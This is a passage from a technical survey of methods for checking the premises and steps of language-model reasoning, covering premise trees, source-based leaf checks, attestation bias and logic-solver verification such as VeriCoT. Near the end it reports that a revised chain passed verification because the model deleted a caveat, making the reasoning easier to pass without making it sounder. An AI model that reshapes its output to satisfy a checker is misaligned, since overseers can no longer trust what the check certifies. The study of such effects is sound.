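The other errors are more worrying for a checker, because NELLIE sometimes "proved" a false statement from facts that were all in its store. Weir and colleagues explain one common pattern with penguins:

- Penguins can fly.
  - Penguins are birds.
  - Birds can fly.

Both premises look true, and a search would find a source for each, but the proof seems to work only because "birds can fly" has two meanings. The step is valid if the premise means that every bird can fly, but that is false. The source supports only the claim that birds generally can fly, and the conclusion doesn't follow from that because penguins may be an exception.

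NELLIE made the same mistake when it concluded that planting a tree harms an ecosystem because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can harm an ecosystem. A checker can guard against this by adding an explicit "all", "most" or "some" to a general premise before testing it, and using the same wording for the source check and the entailment test.

A second pattern is a gradual change of meaning between steps, which Weir and colleagues call semantic drift. One of their examples is a proof that light is needed to cut wood with a saw. The proof rests on two premises, "a saw is used for cutting wood" and "saw requires light". NELLIE supported the second with the fact "seeing requires light", apparently treating "saw" as the past tense of "see".

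### When to stop expanding

NELLIE stops expanding a branch when a sentence in its store entails the premise. Entailer has no such store at test time, so it asks the model whether each statement is true. The model's confidence in the statement without any proof is the direct score. Entailer then generates premises and computes a proof score by multiplying the scores of the premises and the score of the step from them to the statement. It keeps the premises only if the proof score is higher than the direct score. Otherwise the statement becomes a leaf.

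For example, Tafjord and colleagues found that their model was unsure whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, but confident that armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. Suppose the claim's direct score is 0.60, the two premises score 0.98 and 0.97, and the step from premises to claim scores 0.95. The proof score is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90, which is higher than the direct score, so Entailer keeps the expansion. It would not keep one for "Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System", because the model is already almost certain of that claim and a proof could hardly score higher.

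This rule directs effort to the premises the model is uncertain about, but it lets the model's own confidence count as support for a premise. A model asked about Dana's hours might give "Dana works full time" a score of 0.8 because most employees do. Entailer could then accept that premise as a leaf, even though it had no information about Dana's contract.

In the original tests, expanding claims this way explained Entailer's answers but did not make them more accurate. The 11-billion-parameter version got 75.2% of OpenBookQA questions right both with proofs and with direct scores. On QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, it got 75.4% with proofs and 74.1% without, which was not a significant difference. Six annotators reviewed proofs of 100 correct answers and judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of them, compared with 34% for explanations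 from an earlier system, Macaw. They also judged about 90% of the premises correct.

Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions where the proofs gave the wrong answer and the direct scores gave the right one. In 33% of these cases, the model treated a false statement as true, such as that plants in a desert grow closer together to conserve water. Faulty questions accounted for 20%, and faulty reasoning for the remaining 47%. The most common reasoning errors were near-tautologies, in which one premise repeats the claim in slightly different words. Such a step easily passes an entailment test, since any statement entails itself, but it deepens the tree without bringing it closer to evidence. A smaller group of errors resembled the penguin example. One proof concluded that seeds are often found inside a strawberry, because seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit.

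Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, noticed that GPT-3 would accept both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero". They concluded that a single "true" from the model meant little. Their method, named after Socrates' way of questioning, has the model complete both "True, because" and "False, because" for the same claim. It then asks the model separately about each explanation and its negation. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, the branch stops there. If not, the method asks for reasons for and against the explanation. It discards any branch that hasn't reached a consistent statement within two levels.

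The remaining explanations may still conflict, so a program called a MAX-SAT solver looks for the most coherent set of verdicts. It receives a list of weighted constraints and marks each statement true or false so as to satisfy the largest total weight. The weight for believing an explanation is

w = (a − b) / (a + b),

where a is the probability the model gives to "true" for the explanation, and b is the probability it gives to "true" for the negation. Take the claim that Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*, and the explanation that Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the belief has a weight of 0.8. A second constraint, with a weight of 1, says that if the explanation is true then the claim is false. Marking the explanation true and the claim false satisfies both constraints, for a total of 1.8. No other combination scores more than 1, so the solver rejects the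 claim.

On three sets of true-or-false questions, GPT-3 scored 54% to 60% when asked directly and 70% to 85% with maieutic prompting. Some of the gain came from a separate, smaller model that judged which statements supported or contradicted each other. Without that model, accuracy on one of the sets fell from 72.5% to 65.6%. On the same set, a second level of explanations raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.5%, but a third did not raise it further. Jung and colleagues attribute this partly to explanations drifting off topic as the tree gets deeper.

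Testing the negation might catch the gap in the Dana case, since a model with no information about Dana's hours has no good reason to accept "Dana works full time" and reject the opposite. But a model can be consistently wrong. If it treats employees as full-time by default, it will pass the test and the branch will stop at a guess. NELLIE's rule is the safest of the three for a checker that must find unsupported premises, although it will leave some true premises unproved because nobody wrote them down.

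### From a list of facts to Wikipedia

NELLIE needs a clean list of short facts, which few subjects have. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) presents TreeWise, which adapts NELLIE's search to ordinary documents and replaces its specially trained generator with prompts to ChatGPT.

A Wikipedia passage contains many facts at once and rarely matches the wording of a premise. TreeWise therefore reasons forward from passages as well as backward from the claim. It retrieves passages that may bear on the claim and checks whether one of them entails it. If none does, it prompts the model to list short statements that follow from the passages, then to propose premises that would prove the claim, preferably using those statements. A step can have more than two premises. TreeWise also merges paraphrases, such as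 "Dana works full time" and "Dana is a full-time employee", to avoid the duplicate searches on which NELLIE often wasted time.

TreeWise answered 79.2% of the EntailmentBank questions correctly with WorldTree as its source and 73.2% with Wikipedia. A simpler method, in which ChatGPT retrieved facts once and wrote the whole tree in one go, scored 68.7% with WorldTree and 57.6% with Wikipedia. The search therefore helped more with Wikipedia, the messier source. It helped less on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. TreeWise scored 51.3% on those questions, and the simpler method scored 48.5%.

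These figures are for versions with an entailment filter trained on GPT-4's judgments of whether premises were relevant and sufficient. With an ordinary filter, TreeWise's accuracy dropped to 72.8% with WorldTree, 69.0% with Wikipedia and 46.1% on HotpotQA. Weir and colleagues also report that the trained filter produced better trees, but GPT-4 graded those trees by the same criteria it had used to label the filter's training data. The gain in accuracy is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on GPT-4's grades.

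### What newer systems change

Newer models can write a whole tree at once. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), the model gives a single structured reply that states what would make the claim true, what would make it false, and a list of steps with the premises that each one uses. A program confirms that every cited premise exists and that no step depends on itself. If the format is wrong, the model gets one chance to fix it, and only 2 of 4,085 runs still failed after that. The program checks only the tree's structure, so a separate check is needed to test whether the premises are true and whether they entail the conclusion.

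Other work gives the model less control over the search. In Toroghi, Pesaranghader and colleagues' *LLM-Based Typed Hyperresolution for Commonsense Reasoning with Knowledge Bases* (2025), a program assumes the claim is false and searches up to tens of thousands of rules for a contradiction. A language model fills gaps between differently worded rules, for example by judging that a recipe that "packs some heat" is "spicy". The program also tracks what kind of thing each rule is about, so it is unlikely to apply a rule about small animals to small vehicles. When the model makes a bad link, such as treating cuttlefish as a fish, a person can add a "repair axiom" that overrides it. Unlike a correction to a single answer, the repair also applies to later questions.

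Backward search isn't always better when the facts and rules are all available. *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) starts from the given facts, applies rules to them, and stores every new conclusion for use in other branches. If a fact meets only some of a rule's conditions, the system identifies the missing ones and looks for them among the stored facts. Given Dana's 14 months and the full-time rule, it should identify "Dana works full time" as the missing condition, fail to find it, and abandon that branch. With GPT-4o on five sets of logic problems, LogicTree averaged 95.6%, compared with 81.6% for LAMBADA, an earlier backward-chaining system, and 72.0% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. LogicTree also stores results and ranks its options, so the direction of the search may explain only part of its lead. These problems supply the relevant facts and rules, which makes them easier than checking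 a claim that comes without them.

*Safin-1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses a logic solver to run the search and calls on the model only when the solver gets stuck. This often happens because two sentences that a person would connect have become unrelated formulas. For example, the solver can't link a formula for Dana working 38 hours a week to one for full-time staff getting leave without a rule about which hours count as full time. The model proposes the missing rule, called a "semantic bridge", and the finished proof lists every bridge it used so a reader can inspect the assumptions. The system averaged 91.8% on four reasoning benchmarks. It beat every other model tested except Claude Opus 5, which did better without the solver, whether it answered directly or reasoned step by step.

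## Checking the leaves against documents and the facts of the case

The Dana tree ends in three leaves: the 12-month rule for full-time staff, Dana's length of service and Dana's full-time hours. To check a leaf, the checker chooses a source that could show whether it is true, picks out the relevant passages, and decides whether they support the leaf, contradict it or do neither.

### Choosing sources and passages

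Each leaf needs a source other than the answer being tested, and the right source depends on the leaf. The 12-month rule has to come from a document with authority over the case, here the staff handbook. Dana's length of service has to come from the user's question or a personnel record. A general fact, such as "metals conduct electricity", can come from a reference work or a fact collection like NELLIE's.

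The date of the source matters too. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested a model on rumors from breaking news and gave it only articles published within two days of each event, so that it couldn't get the answer from later reporting. The checker needs the version of the handbook that applies to Dana's leave.

When a search misses a passage, the result looks the same as if nobody had recorded the fact. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, describe a checker that found the right sentence about falling sales of Nike clothing but left out the heading "NORTH AMERICA" several lines above it. It rejected a correct claim because the sentence didn't name the region. Evidence may also be spread over several passages. One might mention a company's first acquisition of 2020, another its second, and a third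 the reason for both. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that scoring passages one at a time can't detect a missing link or a conflict between them, so a checker needs to judge the selected passages together.

### Why "not found" is different from "false"

*LLMpedia* (2026), which fact-checks a model's encyclopedic knowledge, has its judge choose among three verdicts. Evidence supports a claim if it states the claim or the claim follows directly from it. Evidence refutes a claim only if it contains a statement that can't be true together with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim says 1850. In every other case the evidence is insufficient. Without this explicit rule, the judge marked claims as refuted when the evidence just didn't mention them, which inflated the number of claims counted as false.

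For the leave question, a contract that says "part time" would make the assistant's answer wrong, but a missing contract only leaves it unsettled.

Sources can also disagree. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a fourth verdict when the evidence both supports and refutes a claim and nothing resolves the conflict. Metropolitansky and Larson let their human annotators resolve a conflict by publication date, but not by which article seemed more trustworthy.

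Automatic checkers have done very poorly on these middle verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a fact-checking competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

### When a missing entry does mean "no"

A missing entry is sometimes evidence. If Dana isn't on a complete list of the company's full-time staff, then Dana doesn't work full time. But if the list covers only one office, or only the first 20 search results, Dana could be missing from it and still work full time.

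Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) state the condition formally in *When Absence Is Evidence*. A missing entry justifies "no" only if the evidence is complete for its scope, S(E), and everything the question asks about, S(q), falls within that scope (S(q) ⊆ S(E)). Otherwise the verdict is "unknown".

They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, none of them a frontier model, on 2,500 pairs of examples. The examples in each pair had the same question and the same listed facts, and differed only in the coverage of the source. With a plain prompt, the models answered "no" when they should have answered "unknown" in 41%, 37% and 76% of cases, respectively. When the prompt stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rates fell to 12%, 28% and 25%.

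The models did much better when the source stated its coverage. With the improved prompt, they got both examples right in 95% to 100% of pairs where one source was explicitly complete and the other explicitly partial. When the models had to infer coverage from the type of source, they got both right in 6% to 15% of pairs, mostly because they treated partial sources as complete. A simple precaution is to label each source in advance with what it covers completely.

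### Common knowledge and claims that need inference

Some leaves have no source because they are too obvious to write down. Concluding that Dana has at least 12 months' service requires the premise that 14 is more than 12, which the handbook doesn't state. Metropolitansky and Larson told annotators to mark even "The capital of the United States is Washington, D.C." as lacking evidence if the articles didn't mention it. That strict rule makes sense for testing whether an answer stays within its sources, but it would leave many branches of a premise tree unfinished.

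*HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) presents a summary checker that doesn't require support for some background facts, including arithmetic, definitions, calendar calculations and which places lie within which others. Any statement about the subject of the source still needs support, even if it is widely known.

Under this rule, "14 is more than 12" needs no source, but "Dana works full time" does, however common full-time work is. "38 hours a week counts as full time" also needs a source because it concerns this company's policy, even though it sounds like a definition.

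HalluTree labels each supporting fact as evidence or background, so a reader can see which ones are assumptions. Background facts can go out of date. An example in HalluTree's prompt lists "The current year is 2025" as background, which was true when Oomen and colleagues wrote it but not after 2025.

HalluTree also separates extractive claims, which a checker can read directly from a source, from inferential claims, which require reasoning. "Full-time staff qualify after 12 months" is extractive because it appears in the handbook. "Dana qualifies" is inferential because it depends on both the handbook and the facts of the case.

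Two small entailment models check each extractive claim, and HalluTree rejects the claim only if both label it unsupported. For an inferential claim, GPT-4o gathers supporting facts and judges whether they support the claim. It then writes out numbered premises and steps and checks them one by one. HalluTree accepts a summary only if it accepts every checkable claim in it.

Oomen and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts. Over five datasets, HalluTree averaged 74.6%, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning 72.6%, and the specialized model Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 76.1%. HalluTree did best on WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims, 58% of them inferential, but it led Bespoke-MiniCheck there by only 0.7 points on 358 examples.

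Treating every claim as extractive lowered HalluTree's average to 67.2%, and treating every claim as inferential lowered it to 72.6%, which suggests that separating the two types helps. But on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, treating every claim as extractive cut the score from 68.5% to 58.4%, even though only about 2% of the claims were inferential. Such a large drop from reclassifying so few claims makes it doubtful that the separation explains the whole gain.

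HalluTree's prompt for inferential claims also includes instructions not to be "pedantic" and to reject only claims that are clearly refutable. With those instructions, the model could easily accept the Dana answer, so a checker meant to find missing premises needs stricter ones.

### Giving each sub-claim its own evidence

Akhter and colleagues studied which evidence to give a model when it checks a claim in parts. They compared repeated evidence, where all the evidence for the whole claim appeared again after each sub-claim, with aligned evidence, where each sub-claim appeared with only the passages that human annotators had selected for it.

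Their main dataset came from PHEMEPlus, a collection of Twitter rumors linked to news articles. It had 399 complex claims, split into 1,169 sub-claims that annotators labeled true, false or unverified. The model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole claim was true or false. The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

| What the model saw | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
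| Whole claim, not split | 56.4% |
| Repeated evidence, human verdicts on sub-claims | 58.7% |
| Aligned evidence, human verdicts on sub-claims | 62.7% |
| Repeated evidence, no verdicts | 58.1% |
| Aligned evidence, no verdicts | 54.9% |
| Repeated evidence, Qwen's own verdicts | 43.4% |
| Aligned evidence, Qwen's own verdicts | 59.6% |

Splitting helped most when the model had both aligned evidence and correct verdicts on the parts. This is a best case because a real checker has no human verdicts. When Qwen used its own verdicts, it scored 3 points higher with splitting than without if the evidence was aligned, but its scores varied by about that much between runs. It scored 13 points lower with splitting if the evidence was repeated.

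Two other datasets had neither aligned evidence nor human verdicts on sub-claims, so Akhter and colleagues could test only repeated evidence without verdicts. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, splitting lowered macro-F1 from 75.5% to 68.8%. On 163 claims about COVID-19, splitting lowered macro-F1 from 73.7% to 72.5%, which was not significant.

For the leave question, these results favor showing the checker the handbook's leave section alongside the 12-month rule, and the user's question alongside Dana's length of service. The checker should then pass its verdicts and the passages up the tree.

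Akhter and colleagues also argue that an "unverified" verdict does less damage than a wrong one. A smaller graph-based model left 35% of sub-claims unverified, compared with 16% for Qwen. It was much worse at classifying sub-claims (a macro-F1 of 45.8% against 56.9%), yet its verdicts with aligned evidence led to a similar score on whole claims (58.4% against 59.6%). The argument is plausible, but the graph model's score varied by 12 points between runs. The model also almost never labelled a sub-claim false. It found only 4% of the false ones, so it would miss most contradictions.

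### Following a claim back through intermediate texts

Sometimes a model writes an answer without being given the original documents. To summarize a book, for instance, a program may have a model summarize short passages, then summarize those summaries, and repeat until one text is left. An error can enter at any stage. Metropolitansky and Larson's VeriTrail method checks the final text and looks for the stage where the error entered.

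It needs a record of every intermediate text and of which texts went into producing it. This record forms a graph like the one for reasoning steps, but the links show what the model received as input, and no one has to guess them. VeriTrail works backward through the graph, checking one claim at a time:

1. It takes the texts that the model used to write the final answer, splits them into sentences and numbers each one.
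2. A language model picks the sentences that strongly suggest the claim, or part of it, is true or false. The program discards any sentence number that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent a quotation.
3. The model gives a verdict of "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive". If it found no relevant sentences, the verdict is automatically "not fully supported".
4. VeriTrail moves back to earlier texts. After "fully supported" or "inconclusive", it follows only the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence. After "not fully supported", it follows the inputs of all the texts it has just checked, in case it overlooked something.
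5. It stops when it has no new texts to check, or after q "not fully supported" verdicts in a row.

Suppose a program summarizes each chapter of the handbook, combines the chapter summaries into one overview, and answers questions from the overview. It answers that all staff qualify for 16 weeks after 12 months. The overview and the summary of the leave chapter both support this, but the chapter itself limits the rule to full-time staff. VeriTrail finds the last round with a "fully supported" verdict and attributes the error to the stage that supplied the evidence in that round. In this example, the error is in the chapter summary, which omitted "full-time". If the first q verdicts are all "not fully supported", VeriTrail attributes the error to the final answer.

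The label "not fully supported" covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. A premise-tree checker using this method would need to separate the two, as Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators did before the labels were merged.

### VeriTrail's results

Metropolitansky and Larson built two datasets that include all the intermediate texts. FABLES+ has 734 claims from summaries of 22 books averaging 118,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. DiverseSumm+ has 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. GraphRAG, which organizes documents into a network of people, things and relationships, produced those answers and more than 100,000 intermediate texts. Annotators found that 14% of the book claims and 26% of the news claims were not fully supported. They often disagreed on the news claims (their agreement score was 0.49, where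 1 is perfect), so some of those labels are debatable.

In the table, precision and recall are for unsupported claims, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. VeriTrail and the retrieval method used GPT-4o. The next two methods gave a model the whole source, or as much of it as would fit, and the last three used trained entailment models.

| Method | Macro-F1, books / news | Recall, books / news | Precision, books / news |
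|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 74.0% / 76.6% | 86.5% / 89.8% | 44.1% / 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 84.5% / 79.5% | 70.8% / 55.9% | 75.6% / 84.5% |
| Retrieval | 69.6% / 75.1% | 69.8% / 57.5% | 39.6% / 66.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.1% / 49.8% | 31.2% / 70.1% | 33.7% / 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60.7% / 62.9% | 17.7% / 29.1% | 68.0% / 60.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 62.2% / 72.1% | 60.4% / 43.3% | 29.9% / 75.3% |
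| AlignScore | 59.6% / 60.4% | 61.5% / 55.1% | 26.8% / 37.6% |
| INFUSE | 40.5% / 20.0% | 82.3% / 100% | 17.0% / 24.6% |

The results depend heavily on q. With q = 1, VeriTrail caught most of the unsupported claims, but around half of its flags were wrong. With q = 3, far more of its flags were right because it had more chances to find evidence it had missed. But it also had more chances to accept an unsupported claim by mistake, and on the news data it missed 44% of them.

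VeriTrail's lead came only partly from tracing through intermediate texts. Metropolitansky and Larson tested a version that kept the tracing but chose passages by text similarity, as the retrieval method does. On a sample of the news data, its best macro-F1 was 77.7%, between retrieval (72.2%) and the full method (81.2%). On a sample of the books, it scored 61.5%, below both retrieval (66.6%) and the full method (69.2%), so the benefit there apparently came from having a language model select the sentences.

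VeriTrail traced 47% of the errors it caught in book summaries to the stage that first combined summaries of passages. In the news answers, it traced 41% to reports on groups of related people and things. Different versions of VeriTrail gave similar breakdowns, but people had labeled only the final claims, so the experiment couldn't show whether VeriTrail had traced the errors to the right stages.

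### When the model answers from memory

A checker may mark a leaf as supported because the claim was in the model's training data, even though the passage doesn't support it. Researchers call this attestation bias. In one of VeriTrail's errors, the model marked as supported a claim that NVIDIA works with other "tech giants". The articles mentioned Google and Oracle but never described them as tech giants.

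*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) introduced a test that keeps the conclusion and replaces the premise with a random one about the same people or places. In an example from *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), "George Bush was the governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the replacement premise, "George Bush lives in Texas", does not. A model that still answers "entails" after the change may be relying on what it knows about Bush.

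To measure the bias, Cheng and colleagues first ask the model whether it believes each conclusion without any premise. The score is

bias = P(model says "entails" | it believes the conclusion) − P(model says "entails" | it does not).

If a model answers "entails" for 40% of the conclusions it treats as true and 15% of the others, its bias is 25 points. Four older open models had biases of 19 to 33 points on the random premises. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the range to 14 to 23 points, and training on made-up but logically valid examples lowered it to 6 to 13.

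*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that suits leaf checking better. The model gives a verdict and cites the sentences behind it. The program deletes those sentences and prompts the model again, for four rounds. A model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". The table shows results on FEVER, a set of short claims paired with Wikipedia articles. The last two columns give the remaining accuracy as a share of the initial accuracy. Lower is better, because the model should no longer be able to support its verdict.

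| Model | Initial accuracy | Left after one deletion | Left after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

The two fine-tuned versions of Llama score almost equally on an ordinary accuracy test, but one keeps nearly all its verdicts after its evidence is deleted. Some verdicts that survive the first deletion may be legitimate, because another sentence in the article can support the same claim. The figures after four deletions are therefore better evidence of reliance on memory. Training with deletions can make a model too cautious. On a set of climate claims, initial accuracy was 74.9% with this training, compared with 84.5% with ordinary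 fine-tuning.

A separate entailment model may not catch the problem. *Cited but Unused* (2026) changed facts in the retrieved passages, so an answer that gave the original fact had to come from memory. An entailment model scored each claim in Qwen 2.5 7B's answers against the passage the claim cited. The scores separated claims based on memory from claims based on the passage with an AUROC of only 0.53, barely better than chance. On average, the claims from memory scored higher, although the passages no longer contained the facts those claims stated.

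Other tests change the evidence instead of deleting it. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) first asks for a verdict on the claim alone, which shows how much the model can answer from memory. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) does the same, then supplies fabricated evidence for the opposite verdict. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) finds that models grading answers often ignore a reference answer that conflicts with the one they would otherwise accept, but follow it reliably when the two agree. For the leave question, someone could change "12 months" to "15 months" in a copy of the handbook and run the check again. A checker that uses the passage should then report that it contradicts the 12-month rule.

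## Checking steps with a logic solver and test scenarios

Documents can confirm the 12-month rule and Dana's 14 months' service, but they can't show whether the two together imply that Dana qualifies. A language model can judge that step, though a lenient one may fill in the missing premise without mentioning it. A logic solver won't fill it in, as long as someone has correctly translated the sentences into formulas first.

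### Looking for a counterexample

A solver tests a step by looking for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It takes the premises P, adds the denial of the conclusion C, and works out whether all of these statements can be true together:

P ⊨ C exactly when P and ¬C cannot all be true.

If the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false, the solver gives an example, and the step is invalid. Otherwise, the solver has proved that the conclusion follows. For an invalid step, a second test checks whether the premises and the conclusion can all be true together, which shows whether the premises leave the conclusion open or rule it out.

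| Premises with the claim denied | Premises with the claim asserted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Possible | The premises entail the claim |
| Possible | Impossible | The premises contradict the claim |
| Possible | Possible | The claim is possible but unproved |
| Impossible | Impossible | The premises contradict each other |

The last row matters because contradictory premises entail every statement, so a checker that ran only the first test would accept any conclusion drawn from them.

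For the leave question, let F mean that Dana works full time, let m be Dana's months of service, and let Q mean that Dana qualifies. The handbook and the question supply three premises, where ↔ means "if and only if":

- F → (Q ↔ m ≥ 12)
- ¬F → (Q ↔ m ≥ 18)
- m = 14

The solver finds a way to satisfy these premises with Q true and another with Q false. Each set of values is a scenario.

| | Scenario where the claim is true | Scenario where the claim is false |
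|---|---|---|
| Dana works full time | Yes | No |
| Months of service | 14 | 14 |
| Months required | 12 | 18 |
| Dana qualifies | Yes | No |

The claim is therefore possible but unproved. The question to ask is whether Dana works full time, because that is the only fact about Dana that differs between the scenarios. Adding F to the premises means Q can no longer be false, so the solver proves the claim, while adding ¬F lets the solver prove that Dana doesn't qualify.

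A careful reader could find both scenarios without a solver, but that gets harder when rules interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a park that charges 37.50 dollars in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but using a discount costs 10 dollars, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with 35.40 dollars asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot answers no. The answer looks right, since (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = 35.75.

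However, the park also sells credits. Each credit costs 60 cents and pays for one dollar of the fee. Credits can cover up to half the fee, but a visitor who uses them gets at most 25% off, which makes the fee 38.125 dollars. Fifteen credits cost 9 dollars, the remaining 23.125 dollars is paid in cash, and the total with tax is 35.34 dollars. The solver found this scenario, in which the senior can pay for entry and has 6 cents left. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

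### Supplying the missing premises

Written reasoning usually leaves out premises that readers take for granted, such as that a father is a parent. A solver given only the written words would reject almost every step. VeriCoT, a method that Feng, Weir and colleagues presented in *VERICOT* (2025), has a language model supply what is missing. It takes the steps of a finished chain of reasoning in order and keeps a growing set of accepted statements:

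1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it still can't after several attempts, VeriCoT marks the step "untranslatable".
2. The solver tests whether the accepted statements contradict the formula. If they do, the step is a "contradiction".
3. The solver tests whether the accepted statements entail the formula. If they do, VeriCoT accepts the step and moves on.
4. Otherwise, the model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them, drops any that contradict the accepted statements, and tests whether the rest are enough to entail the step. If not, the step is "ungrounded".
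5. Optionally, a model judges the new premises. It checks that the source supports those taken from the source, and that those taken from common sense are acceptable.

A chain of reasoning passes only if every step passes. Feng and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the question of whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies for a benefit in 2023.

| Step in the model's reasoning | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source |
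|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. | Document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023. | None | Earlier steps |

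According to the paper, VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the second step had read "Charlie is at most 15". The formulas it gives don't support this. They set an upper limit of 18 on Charlie's age and no lower limit, so an age of 15 or less is consistent with them, and the solver could only classify the step as unproved. To get a contradiction, it would also need the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year, minus one. A reader would assume this premise, but the formulas omit it even in this short, carefully chosen example.

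Letting the model supply premises also creates a risk for the Dana answer. When VeriCoT prompts the model for what else the proof needs, it could supply "Dana works full time" as common sense. That premise contradicts nothing and completes the proof, so the chain would pass unless the judge in the fifth step rejected it. If the chain did pass, the premise would still appear in the list for a reader to question.

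### How often passing chains have right answers

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, using three datasets. ProofWriter has puzzles made of short artificial facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and LegalBench-SARA has questions about US tax law. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's other figures.

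| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | LegalBench-SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Right answers among passing chains | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Right answers among all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Chains that passed and had right answers | 42.5% | 21.3% | 13.2% |
| Share of right answers that passed | 56% | 26% | 17% |
| Share of wrong answers that passed | 11% | 22% | 10% |

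Premise generation accounts for most of the passes. Without it, only 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6% of chains passed.

A pass was informative on ProofWriter, where right answers passed five times as often as wrong ones, but meant little on BioASQ, where the two rates were almost the same. The roughly 86 BioASQ chains that passed were 3 points more accurate than the model was overall, a difference of two or three right answers. On SARA, the difference was about four right answers among 56 passing chains. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

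VeriCoT also certifies few correct answers. Out of every 100 SARA questions, the model answered 80 correctly, and VeriCoT passed the reasoning for only 13.2 of those 80.

Some of the rejections are deserved, because reasoning that reaches a right answer can still include a bad step. In one ProofWriter puzzle, the model correctly concluded that a mouse visits a rabbit, but it also stated that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of one animal eating another. The puzzle says that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT marked the step ungrounded. The conclusion didn't depend on the false statement, but a user who wants sound reasoning would still want to know about it.

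In a BioASQ example, the model wrote that certain channels in cell membranes could deliver large drug molecules. It had also written that the channels admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). VeriCoT added the premise that such drugs exceed this limit, and the solver found the contradiction.

Other rejections come from the limits of the logic. VeriCoT failed a chain about tax on farm labor because one step included the caveat that there "might be jurisdictional implications". Its formulas can express that something is so but not that it might be, so it counted a harmless caveat as an error. Feng and colleagues compared passes with final answers, not with human judgments of each step, so their results can't show how many of the rejected right answers had faulty reasoning.

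A model also judged the premises that VeriCoT supplied. On SARA, it found that the source supported 93.5% of the premises taken from it, and that 83.9% of the common-sense premises were acceptable and 77.0% were necessary. If the judge was right, about one in six common-sense premises was unacceptable, but the solver treats those premises as true.

### Revising the reasoning after a failed check

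When a chain failed, Feng and colleagues showed the model the formulas, the added premises and the errors, and had it revise its reasoning. The table shows the results before and after revision, without the judge.

| | Chains that passed | Right answers | Passed with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% | 42.5% → 54.1% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% → 33.4% | 81.4% → 82.0% | 21.3% → 28.8% |
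| LegalBench-SARA | 15.2% → 25.2% | 80.0% → 81.4% | 13.2% → 21.6% |

Pass rates rose by 8 to 15 points, while accuracy rose or fell by less than 2 points. Revision mostly changed the model's argument rather than its answer. In the mouse puzzle, revision improved the argument by removing the false remark. In the tax example, the chain passed because the model deleted the caveat, which made the reasoning easier to translate but no sounder.

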